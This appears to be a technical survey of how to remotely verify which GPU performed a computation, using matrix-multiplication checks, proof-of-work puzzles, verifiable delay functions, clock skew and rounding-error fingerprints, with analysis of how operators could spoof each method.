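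A verifier may eventually also be able to learn the answer by using a secret key to compute the whole product quickly. Komargodski and colleagues describe two recent papers, one by Vaikuntanathan and Zamir and one by Braverman and Newman, which show how to generate random-looking matrices that the holder of such a key can multiply in near-linear time. The verifier would have to send the matrices themselves, though, because a seed that generated them would presumably give away the key.

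### Rounding, and whether cheaper arithmetic can pass

The 2^−*k* bound holds for exact arithmetic, but GPUs round their results. Even when *C* is correct, *Cx* therefore differs slightly from *A*(*Bx*), and the verifier has to decide how much difference to tolerate.

Alpay and Başaran measure the difference as a fraction:

*ρ* = largest entry of |*A*(*Bx*) − *Cx*| ÷ largest entry of |*Cx*|

They first run correct multiplications on the device, record the largest value of *ρ*, and multiply it by three to get the tolerance. For 16-bit arithmetic on a workstation card, the RTX PRO 6000, this gave a tolerance of 6.06 × 10⁻⁴. They then tried out the check with eight test vectors:

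| Product | *ρ* | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, 16-bit | 3.06 × 10⁻⁴ | Accepted |
| 16-bit, with one bit of the result flipped | 2.01 × 10⁻³ | Rejected |
| 8-bit | 1.58 × 10⁻³ | Flagged |

The tolerance of 6.06 × 10⁻⁴ was three times the largest difference seen during calibration, which implies that this difference was 2.02 × 10⁻⁴. The correct product's difference was 50% larger, so the check would have rejected it without the factor of three.

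The 8-bit product matters for timing because an H100 multiplies 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. If the check accepted 8-bit products, the prover could finish in about half the time, or a chip with half the speed could meet the deadline. In this experiment the check rejected the 8-bit product, but the product's error was only 2.6 times the tolerance. A verifier that tripled the tolerance, perhaps to allow for GPU models that round differently, would have accepted it.

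The verifier could avoid rounding by filling the matrices with small whole numbers, since sums of whole numbers are exact in 32-bit floating point up to about 16.8 million. But the H100 can also multiply 8-bit whole numbers exactly, at about twice its 16-bit speed, which gives the prover another shortcut. It is probably safer to base the deadline on the fastest arithmetic that the check would accept.

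Outputs can sometimes be compared exactly. Alpay and Başaran gave two cards of the same model the same inputs and found that programs with a fixed order of operations produced bit-for-bit identical outputs. Boniardi, Bishop and Haire (2025), in *Validation of GPU Computation in Decentralized, Trustless Networks*, argue that bit-by-bit comparison cannot work across the GPUs of a marketplace, even under controlled conditions, because parallel execution can change the order of additions. That is true of many ordinary AI programs, but a verifier that chooses the program can fix the order. The verifier would still need a GPU of the same model to compute the expected hash, and would lose the advantage of a check that takes little computation.

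### Puzzles on an H100

Monfared and colleagues tested their GEMM challenge on an H100, using 16-bit multiplication and 32-bit addition, the usual mode of its tensor cores. The challenge is a puzzle in the style of Bitcoin mining rather than a single matrix product. The GPU keeps trying until it finds a result that meets a target, and the verifier can make the puzzle harder by choosing a target that fewer results meet. On an otherwise idle chip, solve times at two levels of difficulty followed an exponential distribution, as expected from theory.

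Exponentially distributed solve times are poorly suited to timing hardware. Each attempt is independent of the last, so a GPU that has been trying for a minute is no closer to a solution than one that has just started. The standard deviation of the solve time is as large as its average, with about 5% of honest solves taking more than three times the average and nearly 10% taking less than a tenth of it. A single solve time therefore can't show that a chip is 10% too slow, let alone that the challenge was forwarded to another city.

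Averaging over *n* solves reduces the relative error to about 1/√*n*, so the verifier needs about 10,000 solves to measure a GPU's speed to within 1%. If each solve took ten multiplications on average, at 70 milliseconds each, that would take around two hours of continuous work. The time to compute one fixed product would vary much less. Monfared and colleagues describe GEMM timing as highly reproducible, but the puzzle adds randomness. The puzzle's advantage is that the prover submits only the successful product, so a single check can account for many multiplications.

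They claim that solve times and correct outputs together can distinguish tensor cores from the GPU's ordinary arithmetic cores "with high confidence". This is plausible, because tensor cores multiply matrices many times faster. But they say they did not quantify how often a verifier would accept the wrong kind of chip (the false-positive rate) or reject the right one (the false-negative rate), and they leave the choice of thresholds to future work.

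The paper also contradicts itself about outsourcing, in which the prover passes the puzzle to other hardware. Its comparison table rates the difficulty of outsourcing a GEMM puzzle as "Medium", below that of its hashing puzzle and its memory test. The text, however, calls the GEMM puzzle's resistance to outsourcing "very high" and says that ordinary processors, special-purpose chips and remote clusters can't match the speed of tensor cores.

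"Medium" seems more accurate. The argument in the text holds against ordinary processors, but a remote cluster may be full of tensor cores. The challenge is easy to forward, since the verifier sends only a short seed and the prover needs to return only a hash before the deadline. The work is also easy to divide, so several cheap GPUs could pass for one expensive one. For example, eight GPUs could generate the matrices from the same seed and compute an eighth of the rows each, or, in the puzzle version, try different candidates until one succeeds.

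Continuous GEMM puzzles also use power and take tensor cores away from paying work. Komargodski and colleagues propose using the GPU's normal multiplications as the proof, which could avoid this. They go back to low-rank noise, which takes little computation to subtract from the final product, and prevent the zero-matrix shortcut by basing the proof on intermediate results of the multiplication. The miner has to work through the blocks of the matrices in a set order, and the overhead becomes negligible for large matrices. The method's security depends on an unproven conjecture about solving many related random equations. The method would reduce the overhead of challenges, but the proof would not depend on which chip did the multiplication.

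### How the Chutes marketplace checks its GPUs

Compute marketplaces already have to decide whether to believe what strangers say about their hardware. Chutes runs AI models on GPUs belonging to anonymous suppliers, whom it calls miners. Anyone can join, and miners have an incentive to list a cheap GPU as an expensive one. Chutes' *Security/Integrity* describes a check intended to prevent this, called "Proof of Consecutive VRAM Work" (VRAM is the GPU's own memory).

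The miner's GPU performs consecutive matrix multiplications, and the program returns only diagonal slices of the matrices to avoid transferring them whole. The validator, which acts as the verifier, considers the time taken and the pattern of memory access, which Chutes regards as a signature of the GPU's speed and available memory. The program uses OpenCL, a programming standard for both NVIDIA and AMD hardware. It also creates an encryption key from a random challenge and the GPU's UUID, an identifier that is supposed to be unique to each GPU. Miners who fail a check lose their place on the network.

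Chutes says that the source code for this check is not public, and its description gives no matrix sizes, deadlines or error rates. A miner who knows in advance which slice of a single product to return can compute only that slice, so returning it does not prove that the full multiplication took place, as Chutes claims. One entry of a product takes about 2*N* operations, so a diagonal of *N* entries takes about 2*N*². At *N* = 32,768, a miner could produce the diagonal with 1/32,768 of the work of a full multiplication.

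Consecutive multiplications largely fix this if each one uses the result of the one before. The miner needs every entry of the second-to-last product to compute the diagonal of the last, so he can take the shortcut only at the final step. In a chain of ten multiplications, he would save about 10%. If the multiplications are independent, he could take the shortcut every time. The word "consecutive" suggests a chain, but Chutes does not say how the steps depend on each other.

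A chain would also be easy to check. A validator could pick a few entries of the slice at random and compute each by multiplying a single row through the chain, using about 2*N*² operations per step. The miner has to supply all *N* entries, and computing them row by row would take as long as the full multiplications.

With a well-chosen deadline, such a test can show that hardware with at least a certain speed and amount of memory took part, which is roughly the assurance a marketplace needs. But unless the validator challenges all of a miner's GPUs at the same time, the miner can list ten and have a single fast one answer for each in turn.

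Chutes goes further and claims that the encryption key ties the communication channel to "the verified physical hardware". That would require the test to measure the UUID, but the UUID is a string that the GPU's driver gives to any program that requests it, and the matrix multiplications give the same result whatever the UUID is. A miner who controls the driver can make it return another GPU's UUID. The UUID is also not secret, and if the key depends only on the UUID and the challenge, anyone who knows both can compute the key on any machine.

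The UUID is therefore reliable only if the software reports it truthfully, which Chutes tries to ensure with further checks. Its validator compares files and program code against reference hashes, and a monitoring program is supposed to detect interference with its own code. These checks make falsifying the UUID harder, but they run on a machine that the miner owns. Boniardi and colleagues at Lilypad, another marketplace operator, have proposed building a profile of each computation from its memory use and processor load, sampled through *nvidia-smi*, the NVIDIA tool that displays a GPU's status. A miner could falsify these numbers as well.

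Chutes also has a more secure mode for GPUs such as the H100, in which vendor-key attestation provides the evidence of the GPU's identity.

### Does speed reveal which chip it is?

GPUs of the same model do not all run at the same speed. If each had its own stable speed, timing a matrix multiplication could identify an individual GPU.

The most detailed survey is *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (2022), in which Sinha, Guliani and colleagues tested most of the GPUs in five large computing clusters. Each GPU multiplied the same two matrices, with about 25,000 rows and columns each, 100 times per run in 32-bit arithmetic. Each multiplication took roughly 2.5 seconds on the V100s. Sinha and colleagues calculated the spread as the range of typical times divided by the median, after excluding outliers. They also compared separate runs on the same GPU in three of the clusters.

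| Cluster | GPUs | Cooling | Spread between GPUs | Median variation within one GPU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summit | 27,648 NVIDIA V100 | Water | 8% | 0.12% |
| Longhorn | 416 NVIDIA V100 | Air | 9% | 0.44% |
| Vortex | 216 NVIDIA V100 | Water | 9% | – |
| Frontera | 360 NVIDIA RTX 5000 | Mineral oil | 5% | – |
| Corona | 328 AMD MI60 | Air | 7% | 6.06% |

The slowest outliers took 1.5 times as long as the median GPU. On Summit and Longhorn, the differences between GPUs were far larger than the variation within a single GPU, as a fingerprint requires. On Corona, the two were about the same size.

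Most of the differences come from power management. A V100 may draw at most 300 watts, and when a heavy computation exceeds that limit, the chip lowers its clock frequency until the power falls again. Chips that use more power at a given frequency have to slow down more. Sinha and colleagues followed two GPUs on Vortex that had the same average temperature, 44 °C, and drew almost the same power. One settled at 1,327 MHz and took 8% longer than the other, which settled at 1,440 MHz. The likely reason is manufacturing differences in the silicon. *GEM* (2026), a study of how to distribute AI models over uneven GPUs, explains that such differences affect how much current leaks through a chip and how fast it can run.

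Temperature affects speed less consistently. On the air-cooled Longhorn cluster, GPUs above 78 °C tended to be slow, but the overall correlation between temperature and running time was only 0.46. On the water-cooled Vortex, it was 0.04. Water cooling made temperatures more uniform but did not reduce the spread in speed.

The type of computation matters more. Two programs limited by memory instead of arithmetic varied by 1% or less between Longhorn's GPUs, because they did not use enough power to trigger the power limit. Matrix multiplication is therefore better suited to revealing the differences. In a test with 12 V100s, lowering the limit from 300 to 150 watts increased the spread from 9% to 18%, but a remote verifier cannot enforce such a setting.

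The evidence on whether a GPU keeps its speed is mixed. On Summit, the spread stayed at around 8% on every day of the week over eight weeks. Eight of the ten slowest GPUs in the multiplication test on Longhorn were also outliers when training an image-recognition model. *PAL* (2024), a study of job scheduling, reports that slow GPUs stay slow, but bases this on earlier work by its own authors that appears to be the same survey. *GEM* found that the fastest and slowest GPUs in a server stayed the same when the amount of work per batch changed. *PACER* (2026), a study of GPU power management, summarises earlier research as showing consistent differences between GPUs and very little variation within each.

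Measurements on newer chips show a smaller gap between the variation across GPUs and the variation within one GPU. *PRISM* (Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) timed matrix multiplications on more than 20,000 GPUs in production clusters, from the V100 to the H200. Depending on the test, running times differed by 1.64% to 14.04% between GPUs. When a multiplication was repeated 1,000 times on one GPU of average speed, the times varied by 0.98% to 6.46%. The method may explain some of the contrast with Summit, since *PRISM* timed individual multiplications and Sinha and colleagues compared whole runs. But heat was also a factor, as changes in clock frequency were due to thermal limits set in software 76% of the time. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026), which compares the H100 and H200 under different power limits, also mentions notable differences between individual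 GPUs and puts the variation within one GPU at under 5%, though it did not set out to study either.

Alpay and Başaran call the speed difference between their two workstation cards a "per-part fingerprint" because it was small but consistent. But two cards will almost always differ if measured precisely enough, so the value of such a fingerprint depends on how many chips a verifier could tell apart with it.

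Suppose that chip speeds are spread evenly over a range of 8% and that the verifier can reliably measure them in steps of 0.5%. The verifier could then sort chips into 16 groups, which gives 4 bits of information, while telling a million chips apart takes 20 or more. Each group would contain 1,728 of Summit's GPUs. In practice, most chips are close to the average speed, so the middle groups would be larger and measuring a typical chip would give less than 4 bits. With steps of 0.12%, the median variation on Summit, the verifier would get about 67 groups, or 6 bits. With steps of 6.06%, the corresponding figure for Corona, it could barely distinguish two groups.

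More tests of the same kind would add little information. Running time on the V100 clusters had correlations between −0.97 and −0.99 with clock frequency, so most heavy computations measure the same underlying quantity. *GEM* found that the order of GPUs does not change with batch size, which supports the same conclusion.

The verifier's measurements also depend partly on conditions in the building, such as cooling. Two GPUs on Frontera took more than a second longer than the median, and in response the operators flagged a pump that stirs the cooling oil in the GPUs' cabinet for investigation. If the pump caused the delay, repairing it would change both GPUs' fingerprints. Moving a healthy chip to a warmer rack might also change its fingerprint.

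The variation also makes it harder to confirm the chip model. Golden and colleagues recorded the average clock frequency of 286,212 H100s under full load, and it ranged from about 945 to 1,980 MHz. A deadline that allowed for the slowest of these would give the fastest about twice as long as they needed, leaving time for relaying or other work. A stricter deadline would fail some genuine H100s. The H100 SXM5 and the H200 both have 132 SMs and differ mainly in their memory, so a challenge that depends on arithmetic speed is unlikely to tell them apart.

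Even if a chip's speed were perfectly stable, an operator who wanted to hide that chip could easily imitate it with a faster one of the same model, adjusting the faster chip's clock until the running times matched. Golden and colleagues used administrator access to reduce healthy GPUs to 1,200 MHz when they tested the effect of a slow GPU on a training job.

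## Sequential delay functions on the T4

Several cheap GPUs can split a matrix multiplication and finish as quickly as one expensive GPU, but splitting the work does not speed up a verifiable delay function (VDF). *Verifiable Delay Functions* (Boneh, Bonneau and colleagues, 2018) defines a VDF as a function that takes a set number of sequential steps and has a single correct output, which anyone can check quickly. One proposed use was public random draws, where the delay keeps people from learning the outcome in time to influence it.

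A verifiable delay function (VDF) consists of three algorithms. *Setup* takes the number of steps, *T*, and a security level, and produces public parameters. *Eval* turns an input *x* into an output *y* and a proof, in time *T*. *Verify* accepts or rejects the result, and its running time grows only with the logarithm of *T* or a power of that logarithm. Nobody should be able to find *y* in much less time than *T*, however many processors they have. *Single Squaring Verifiable Delay Function from Time-lock Puzzle* (2022) notes that the guarantee can't be for exactly *T*, because the honest prover already finishes within that time.

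### Repeated squaring

The usual VDF computes

*y* = *x*^(2^*T*) mod *N*

where *N* is the product of two large primes and "mod *N*" means keeping only the remainder after division by *N*. The prover squares *x*, takes the remainder, squares that, and so on, *T* times. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed this in 1996 as a "time-lock puzzle".

Jane Street's *Really Low Latency Multipliers and Cryptographic Puzzles* repeats a small example by Rivest, with *N* = 11 × 23 = 253, *x* = 2 and *T* = 10. The chain of remainders is

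2 → 4 → 16 → 3 → 9 → 81 → 236 → 36 → 31 → 202 → 71

The third squaring gives 256, which leaves a remainder of 3, and the tenth gives the answer, 71. A second processor could compute the last five steps if it knew that the first five ended in 81, but finding that out requires doing the first five. No one has proved that no shortcut exists. Most cryptographers accept this as a conjecture, according to *Preventing Denial of Service Attacks in IoT Networks through Verifiable Delay Functions* (2020), much as they accept that factoring large numbers is hard.

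Someone who knows the factors of *N* can shorten the calculation by using Euler's theorem to replace the exponent with its remainder after division by (11 − 1) × (23 − 1) = 220. Here the exponent is 2^10 = 1,024, which leaves 144, so the answer is 2^144 mod 253. Since 144 = 128 + 16, this can be found by multiplying the remainders of 2^128 and 2^16 when divided by 253, which are 36 and 9. Their product is 324, which leaves 71.

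In this example the shortcut takes eight multiplications instead of ten. With a 2048-bit *N*, it takes roughly 3,000 however long the chain is. For a chain of 2^20 (about a million) squarings, that is about 1/350 of the work. A verifier who chose the primes can therefore check answers quickly without a proof. The primes have to stay secret, since a prover who learned them could use the same shortcut, but the verifier can generate a new *N* for each session. A large quantum computer could factor *N*, so researchers are also working on VDFs that don't depend on factoring. *Papercraft* (Osadnik, Kaviani and colleagues, 2025) implements one using lattice-based cryptography.

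### Checking the answer without the factors

A regulator may want others to be able to check the result too, without giving them the factors. Wesolowski (2018), in *Efficient verifiable delay functions*, found a proof that consists of a single number. Once the prover has sent *y*, the verifier picks a random prime *q*. Dividing 2^*T* by *q* gives a quotient *k* and a remainder *r*. The prover sends π = *x*^*k* mod *N*, and the verifier checks that

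π^*q* · *x*^*r* mod *N* = *y*

This holds for an honest prover because *kq* + *r* = 2^*T*. If *q* is 7 in the example above, then 1,024 = 7 × 146 + 2, and the prover sends 2^146 mod 253, which is 31. The verifier computes 31^7 mod 253 = 81, multiplies it by 2^2, and gets 324, which is again 71 mod 253.

The prover must not know *q* before he commits to *y*. If he knew *q* would be 7, he could pick any number for π, say 5, calculate that 5^7 × 2^2 leaves 45, and claim 45 as the output. The check would pass, although the right answer is 71. To avoid an extra message, the two sides can derive *q* from a hash whose input includes *y*. In practice, *q* is too long to guess.

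Computing the proof π can take as long as computing the chain, so the verifier should stop timing when *y* arrives and wait for the proof afterwards.

Krzysztof Pietrzak's proof repeatedly halves the chain. The prover reveals the midpoint, which is 81 in the example. This gives two claims about chains of half the length, and the verifier uses a random number to merge them into one. After about 20 rounds, a chain of 2^20 squarings is short enough for the verifier to compute. The proof contains about 20 numbers instead of one. *A Survey of Two Verifiable Delay Functions* (Boneh, Bünz and Fisch, 2018) compares the two methods, which rely on different mathematical assumptions.

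### Running 256 chains at once

Monfared and colleagues used repeated squaring with Wesolowski's proof to test an NVIDIA T4. They ran 256 chains in parallel, each from a fresh starting value. On an otherwise idle T4, they recorded 100 running times for each of several values of *T*.

The running time grew almost in proportion to the number of squarings, *T*, so a verifier can set the length of the test by choosing *T*. The times also varied much less than those of a hash puzzle, because *T* is fixed in advance, while a hash puzzle, like the matrix-multiplication puzzle, can take many attempts or few. Software on the same machine timed the GPU program, so the results don't include any variation from a network.

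So many chains are used because one chain leaves a GPU almost idle. CGBN, the NVIDIA library that Monfared and colleagues used, splits each large number among at most 32 threads, and a T4 has 2,560 arithmetic cores, so a single chain occupies about 1% of them. With 256 chains, the GPU can run more than 8,000 threads. Monfared and colleagues also describe how to find a suitable number of chains, *M*, by increasing *M*, measuring the time *t*(*M*) for the whole batch, and finding where the throughput *M*/*t*(*M*) peaks.

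But the chains are independent, so an operator could send each one to a different machine. Using many chains keeps the GPU busy but gives up the property that made VDFs attractive. Monfared and colleagues argue that clusters of ordinary processors would do poorly, partly because of the communication between machines. It is hard to see why communication would slow them down, because the machines have nothing to send until the end, and the 256 results of 2,048 bits each total only 66 kilobytes. The verifier could require the prover to hash all the intermediate values together from time to time and restart every chain from the result. That would force the machines to exchange data, but machines in the same rack can do so in microseconds.

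### Faster ways to square

A prover can't compute a single chain faster by adding machines, but he can by using a faster one. *Scalable Time-Lock Puzzle* (2023) measured how quickly various processors square numbers. The last column shows how long each would take to compute a chain of 2^20 squarings.

| Hardware | Clock frequency | Size of *N* | Squarings per second | Time for one chain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
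| Ampere Altra (cloud server) | 3.0 GHz | 2048 bits | 0.26 million | 4.0 s |
| AMD EPYC 7763 (cloud server) | 2.45 GHz | 2048 bits | 0.69 million | 1.5 s |
| Apple M1 Pro (laptop) | 3.23 GHz | 2048 bits | 0.85 million | 1.2 s |
| Apple M1 Pro (laptop) | 3.23 GHz | 1024 bits | 2.26 million | 0.46 s |
| Eric Pearson's FPGA design | 0.16 GHz | 1024 bits | 38.2 million | 0.027 s |

An FPGA is a chip whose circuits the user can configure. Pearson's design is 17 times as fast as the laptop at one-twentieth of the clock frequency, because it takes only about four clock cycles per squaring, compared with about 1,400 on the laptop. Each squaring in the chain has to wait for the previous one, but the multiplications within a squaring can run in parallel. To square a 1024-bit number, a processor splits it into sixteen 64-bit pieces and computes 136 products of pieces. An ordinary processor computes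 a few of these at a time, while an FPGA can compute them all at once.

Pearson built his design for a contest held by the VDF Alliance, a group that promotes hardware for VDFs. In 2019, entrants reduced the time for a 1024-bit squaring from 50 to 28.6 nanoseconds, and Pearson's figure in the table corresponds to 26.2 nanoseconds. Such hardware is not hard to get; Jane Street mentions renting a $5,000 FPGA card from Amazon for less than $3 an hour.

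A custom chip could be faster still. *Low-Latency ASIC Algorithms of Modular Squaring of Large Integers for VDF Evaluation* (Mert, Ozturk and Savas, 2020) describes squaring methods for such chips. A talk from the same year, *Hardware Accelerated RSA*, predicted that one squaring would take less than 10 nanoseconds, and VDF Alliance's *Evaluator ASIC Design* gives the figure as "2 ns?" (question mark in the original). Both figures come from plans, not measurements. At 2 nanoseconds per squaring, a chain of 2^20 squarings would take about 2 milliseconds.

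Using many chains reduces the advantage of this kind of hardware. Pearson's FPGA would take about 7 seconds to compute 256 chains one after the other. If each of its 64 cores could sustain the speed in the table, an EPYC 7763 would finish 256 chains with a 2048-bit *N* in about 6 seconds. Monfared and colleagues propose adjusting the size of *N* and the length of the chains to favour GPUs. This would help only if the deadline were too short for any of these alternatives to meet, and for future chips as well. *Hardware Accelerated RSA* estimates that a custom chip with 1,000 small cores could do ten times as many operations per second as a GPU.

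For public random draws, VDF Alliance's *About VDFs* accepts an attacker up to about ten times as fast as everyone else. That advantage would be far too large for a hardware test, because a prover that fast would finish a one-second chain with 0.9 seconds left for a relay. Hardware also improves over time. Rivest meant his 1999 puzzle, which takes nearly 80 trillion squarings with a 2048-bit *N*, to last 35 years, but an M1 Pro would need about three years.

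### What the solve time depends on

A correct answer shows that someone performed *T* squarings in a row after the challenge went out. If no hardware can square in less than 2 nanoseconds, 2^20 squarings take at least 2 milliseconds. A VDF gives a lower bound on the time that has passed, which is useful on a blockchain, where there is no trusted clock. A verifier that timed the response already knows how much time has passed. It can add a deadline to test whether the prover's hardware reaches a certain speed, but as with any timed computation, it must still determine how many different chips are that fast.

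For one chain,

solve time = *T* × (clock cycles per squaring) ÷ (clock frequency)

The verifier chooses *T*. The number of cycles per squaring depends on the program and the chip's design, so it should be practically the same on every T4. Any difference in solve time between T4s should therefore come from the clock frequency. Chips of one model differ in how far they slow down under a heavy load, but a single chain probably uses too little power to slow any of them down. Most T4s would then run it at the same top frequency, and their solve times would be even more alike than those of matrix multiplications, which would make the chips harder to tell apart however precise the timing.

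The operator can also change the frequency with *nvidia-smi*, a tool that lets anyone with administrator rights fix a GPU's clock at a chosen value. If a squaring takes 10,000 cycles on a chip running at 1,500 MHz, a chain of 2^20 squarings takes 7.0 seconds. Lowering the clock by 15 MHz, or 1%, adds 70 milliseconds.

### Clock skew

Two chips set to the same frequency still run at slightly different speeds, because quartz oscillators drive a computer's clocks and no two oscillators are identical. These differences carry some information about identity. Kohno, Broido and Claffy (2005) showed in *Remote Physical Device Fingerprinting* that a remote observer can measure them over the internet.

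They measured clock skew, the rate at which a clock gains or loses time. If a computer's clock advances by 3,600.18 seconds in an hour, it gains 50 microseconds per second, and its skew is 50 parts per million (ppm). Many computers include a reading of an internal clock in every packet they send over TCP, the internet's main protocol for connections. The observer notes when each packet arrives and compares the time that has passed on the two clocks:

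offset = time passed on the sender's clock − time passed on the observer's clock

The offsets, plotted over time, lie around a line whose slope is the skew. A constant network delay doesn't affect the slope, but a varying delay can only make packets late, which pushes points down. Kohno and colleagues therefore fitted a line along the top edge of the points, where the packets had the least delay. This lets the method detect differences of a few microseconds per second across a network whose delays vary by milliseconds. They measured one laptop from home, office and public networks on both coasts of North America, and all their estimates were within 0.67 ppm of each other.

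In another test, they observed 69 apparently identical PCs in a university computer lab for 38 days. The skews ranged from −5.94 to 49.28 ppm. The largest difference between daily estimates for a single PC averaged 0.71 ppm, but reached 5.32 ppm for one PC. Only some of the PCs were easy to tell apart, as expected, because a range of 55 ppm has room for only 55 groups that are 1 ppm wide.

Kohno and colleagues estimated from a recording of internet backbone traffic that clock skew reveals about six bits of information about a device, which would divide a million chips into 64 groups of over 15,000 each. They write that their techniques "do not provide unique serial numbers for devices" and expect them to be most useful for showing that a device was *not* involved in something. Skew also worked well alongside other clues. When they matched anonymised internet addresses to real ones by how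 long each computer had been running, 58% of the matches were correct. Discarding pairs whose skews differed by more than 3 ppm raised this to 88%. *On Reliability of Clock-skew-based Remote Computer Identification*, published nine years later, concludes that the distribution of skews in a real network makes precise identification hard or even impossible.

The host, not the GPU, sends TCP packets, and the timestamps come from the host's clock, so this fingerprint would belong to the host. It would stay the same if the operator replaced the GPU and change if he moved the GPU to another server. If the customer rents a virtual machine, the fingerprint might not describe the host accurately either. Kohno and colleagues tested five virtual machines on one computer and found clock skews of more than 400 ppm that changed over time.

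To fingerprint the GPU, the verifier would need readings from a clock on the GPU's own board. A long chain of squarings could in principle serve as one, since it takes a fixed number of clock cycles. But if the clocks on two boards differ by 20 ppm, the seven-second chain takes 0.14 milliseconds longer on one than on the other. Changing the clock setting by 1% changes the running time by 500 times as much. The verifier would have to keep the GPU at a fixed frequency and run chains for hours, and the result would still identify the oscillator on the board, which someone could replace. Kohno and colleagues did not study temperature rigorously, and it could matter more in a server full of hot GPUs than it did for their laptop.

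Clock skew is also easy to fake. Kohno and colleagues suggest that users who want to avoid recognition turn off the timestamps, encrypt them, or multiply them by a random factor. They also tested *honeyd*, a program that simulates a network of computers to attract attackers, and noticed that all 200 simulated computers had almost the same skew, which showed that they were one machine. In the next major version, *honeyd*'s programmer gave each simulated computer its own random skew.

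An operator who wants to impersonate a particular GPU can measure its clock skew, as the verifier does. If the substitute's clock gains 12 microseconds per second and the original's gains 37, the operator's software only has to add 25 microseconds to the reported time for every second. The GPU could prevent this by signing its clock readings with a built-in key, but then the key would already identify the chip.

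## Numerical fingerprints and why they stop at the chip model

A chain of squarings gives the same result on every working machine. But most AI workloads use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest, so two working GPUs can multiply the same matrices and get products that differ in the last digits. A verifier who knows these differences can use the ones in the answer as a fingerprint, without timing the computation.

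### Where the last digits come from

FP16, a common 16-bit format, has 11 binary digits of precision. Between 2,048 and 4,096, it can represent only even numbers. The sum 2,048 + 1 falls halfway between two of them and rounds down to 2,048, so the order of addition changes the result:

(2,048 + 1) + 1 = 2,048

2,048 + (1 + 1) = 2,050

Each entry of a large matrix product is a sum of thousands of terms. The GPU divides the sum into pieces in a way that depends on the kernel, the program it runs. NVIDIA's libraries contain many kernels for the same operation and select one based on the GPU and the size of the matrices. Two GPU models can therefore add the same terms in different orders.

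Some kernels also use fused multiply-add, which rounds only once, whereas separate instructions round after the multiplication and again after the addition. For example, with three significant digits, separate instructions round 1.01 × 1.01 = 1.0201 to 1.02, and subtracting 1.02 leaves zero. A fused instruction subtracts before it rounds and gets 0.0001.

Tensor cores differ in how their hardware adds several products at a time. Suppose a circuit with four decimal digits adds 1,000, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. If it lines the numbers up with the largest and drops everything after the fourth digit, it gets 1,000. If it keeps one extra digit, it gets 1,001.2, which rounds to 1,001. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) presents a software model with settings for the number of products per step, the number of extra digits and the rounding rule. AMD has changed its method with each generation.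 According to *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026), the CDNA 1 design behaves as if it rounded only once, after an exact sum, while CDNA 2 adds in pairs and CDNA 3 lines up 16-bit numbers as in the example.

### Eleven GPUs and a P100 with four answers

In *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023) ran the same trained image-recognition networks on the same inputs on 75 platforms and got up to 26 different outputs. The 64 platforms that used ordinary processors produced between 3 and 16 different outputs, depending on the network. The 11 that used GPUs produced 8 to 10.

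Schlögl and colleagues write that these deviations could uniquely identify the GPU, which was true of the GPUs they had. But they define a platform by its chip design, core count and memory size. Two cards of the same model in matching machines would count as one platform, so the finding is about telling kinds of machine apart, not individual cards.

The differences between GPUs came largely from how the software chose to compute convolutions, which the networks rely on. A convolution slides a small filter across an image, and a GPU can compute it in several ways. Some methods turn it into matrix multiplication, while Winograd's method needs fewer multiplications but rounds at more points. TensorFlow timed each method once, just before the first run, and used the fastest. On a GTX 1650 and an RTX 2070, it chose the same methods for the first 15 convolutions. The results diverged only in the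 last three, where the RTX 2070 used matrix multiplication and the GTX 1650 used Winograd's method.

A single timing is easy to disturb, for example with other traffic on the bus. In 33 runs of one network on one P100, TensorFlow chose six different sequences of methods, and the P100 produced four different results. Across all the GPU tests, 39 of 99 outputs varied between runs. The host computer could also influence which methods TensorFlow chose.

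Ordinary processors gave the same output in every run, but that output depended on how many cores were in use. Nine processor designs produced five different results with two cores and only three with 16, because each core's share of the work became too small to fill the widest arithmetic instructions. A numerical fingerprint therefore depends partly on how the machine is set up.

### Identifying the GPU behind a language model

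Customers of an AI service never run programs on the provider's GPU and see only the answers. In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024) tested whether the answers are enough to identify the hardware. They asked language models for random words and recorded the logits, the scores a model assigns to candidates for the next word. They trained a classifier on the bit patterns of these scores, using 256 queries for each configuration.

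| GPUs | What else varied | Configurations | Accuracy | Random guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100, RTX A6000, L40S | Number format, kernel | 18 | 83.9% | 5.6% |
| L40, A40 | Number format, kernel, division of work between GPUs | 16 | 99.1% | 6.3% |
| L40, A40 (same data, identifying only the GPU) | – | 2 | 98.5% | 50% |
| AMD MI300X, H100, L40, A40 | Number format, number of GPUs | 8 | 97.3% | 12.5% |

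The tests with the L40 and A40 ran SGLang, software that companies use to serve language models, on rented cloud GPUs, which is close to what a customer would face. In the 18-way test, every mistake involved FP16, where the classifier was right between 64% and 74% of the time. It was always right about BF16, a 16-bit format with three fewer bits of precision than FP16, perhaps because BF16's rounding errors are about eight times as large.

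In all these tests, the researchers knew which language model was running and could run it on each type of GPU beforehand. For language models the classifier had not been trained on, Zhang and colleagues tested only whether it could distinguish number formats, not GPUs. Its accuracy ranged from 22.7% to 60.3%, compared with 25% for guessing.

Batch size, the number of requests a GPU processes together, also changes the scores. A verifier needs reference data for each common batch size, and on a busy service the batch size may change from moment to moment. A provider that wants to hide its hardware can flip random bits in the scores with almost no overhead. Like Tee and Happel's matching procedure, the classifier always picks one of the configurations on record, even for an unfamiliar GPU.

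A second method uses "border inputs", images that the researchers adjust until two machines classify the same image differently, for example as a frog and a plane. They could make such images for an RTX 8000 and an H100, but not for an RTX 8000 and an RTX 2080 Ti. The classifier also failed on that pair, though it separated the A100 from both with 100% accuracy (measured on its training images). The RTX 8000 and RTX 2080 Ti are different products with the same chip design, the TU102. A buyer who paid for one and received the other could not detect the swap with either method.

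### A hash of rounding errors

*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) describes ways to encrypt AI models to stop stolen copies from working on unapproved hardware. One method derives the key from rounding errors. A short program uses a fixed random seed to create an input and a three-layer network, so every machine starts with the same numbers. It then runs the network on batches of different sizes, each made up of copies of the input.

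The library switches kernels as the batch size changes, and the outputs drift slightly, although every copy would produce the same output in exact arithmetic. The program adds up the drift for each batch size and hashes the list of totals.

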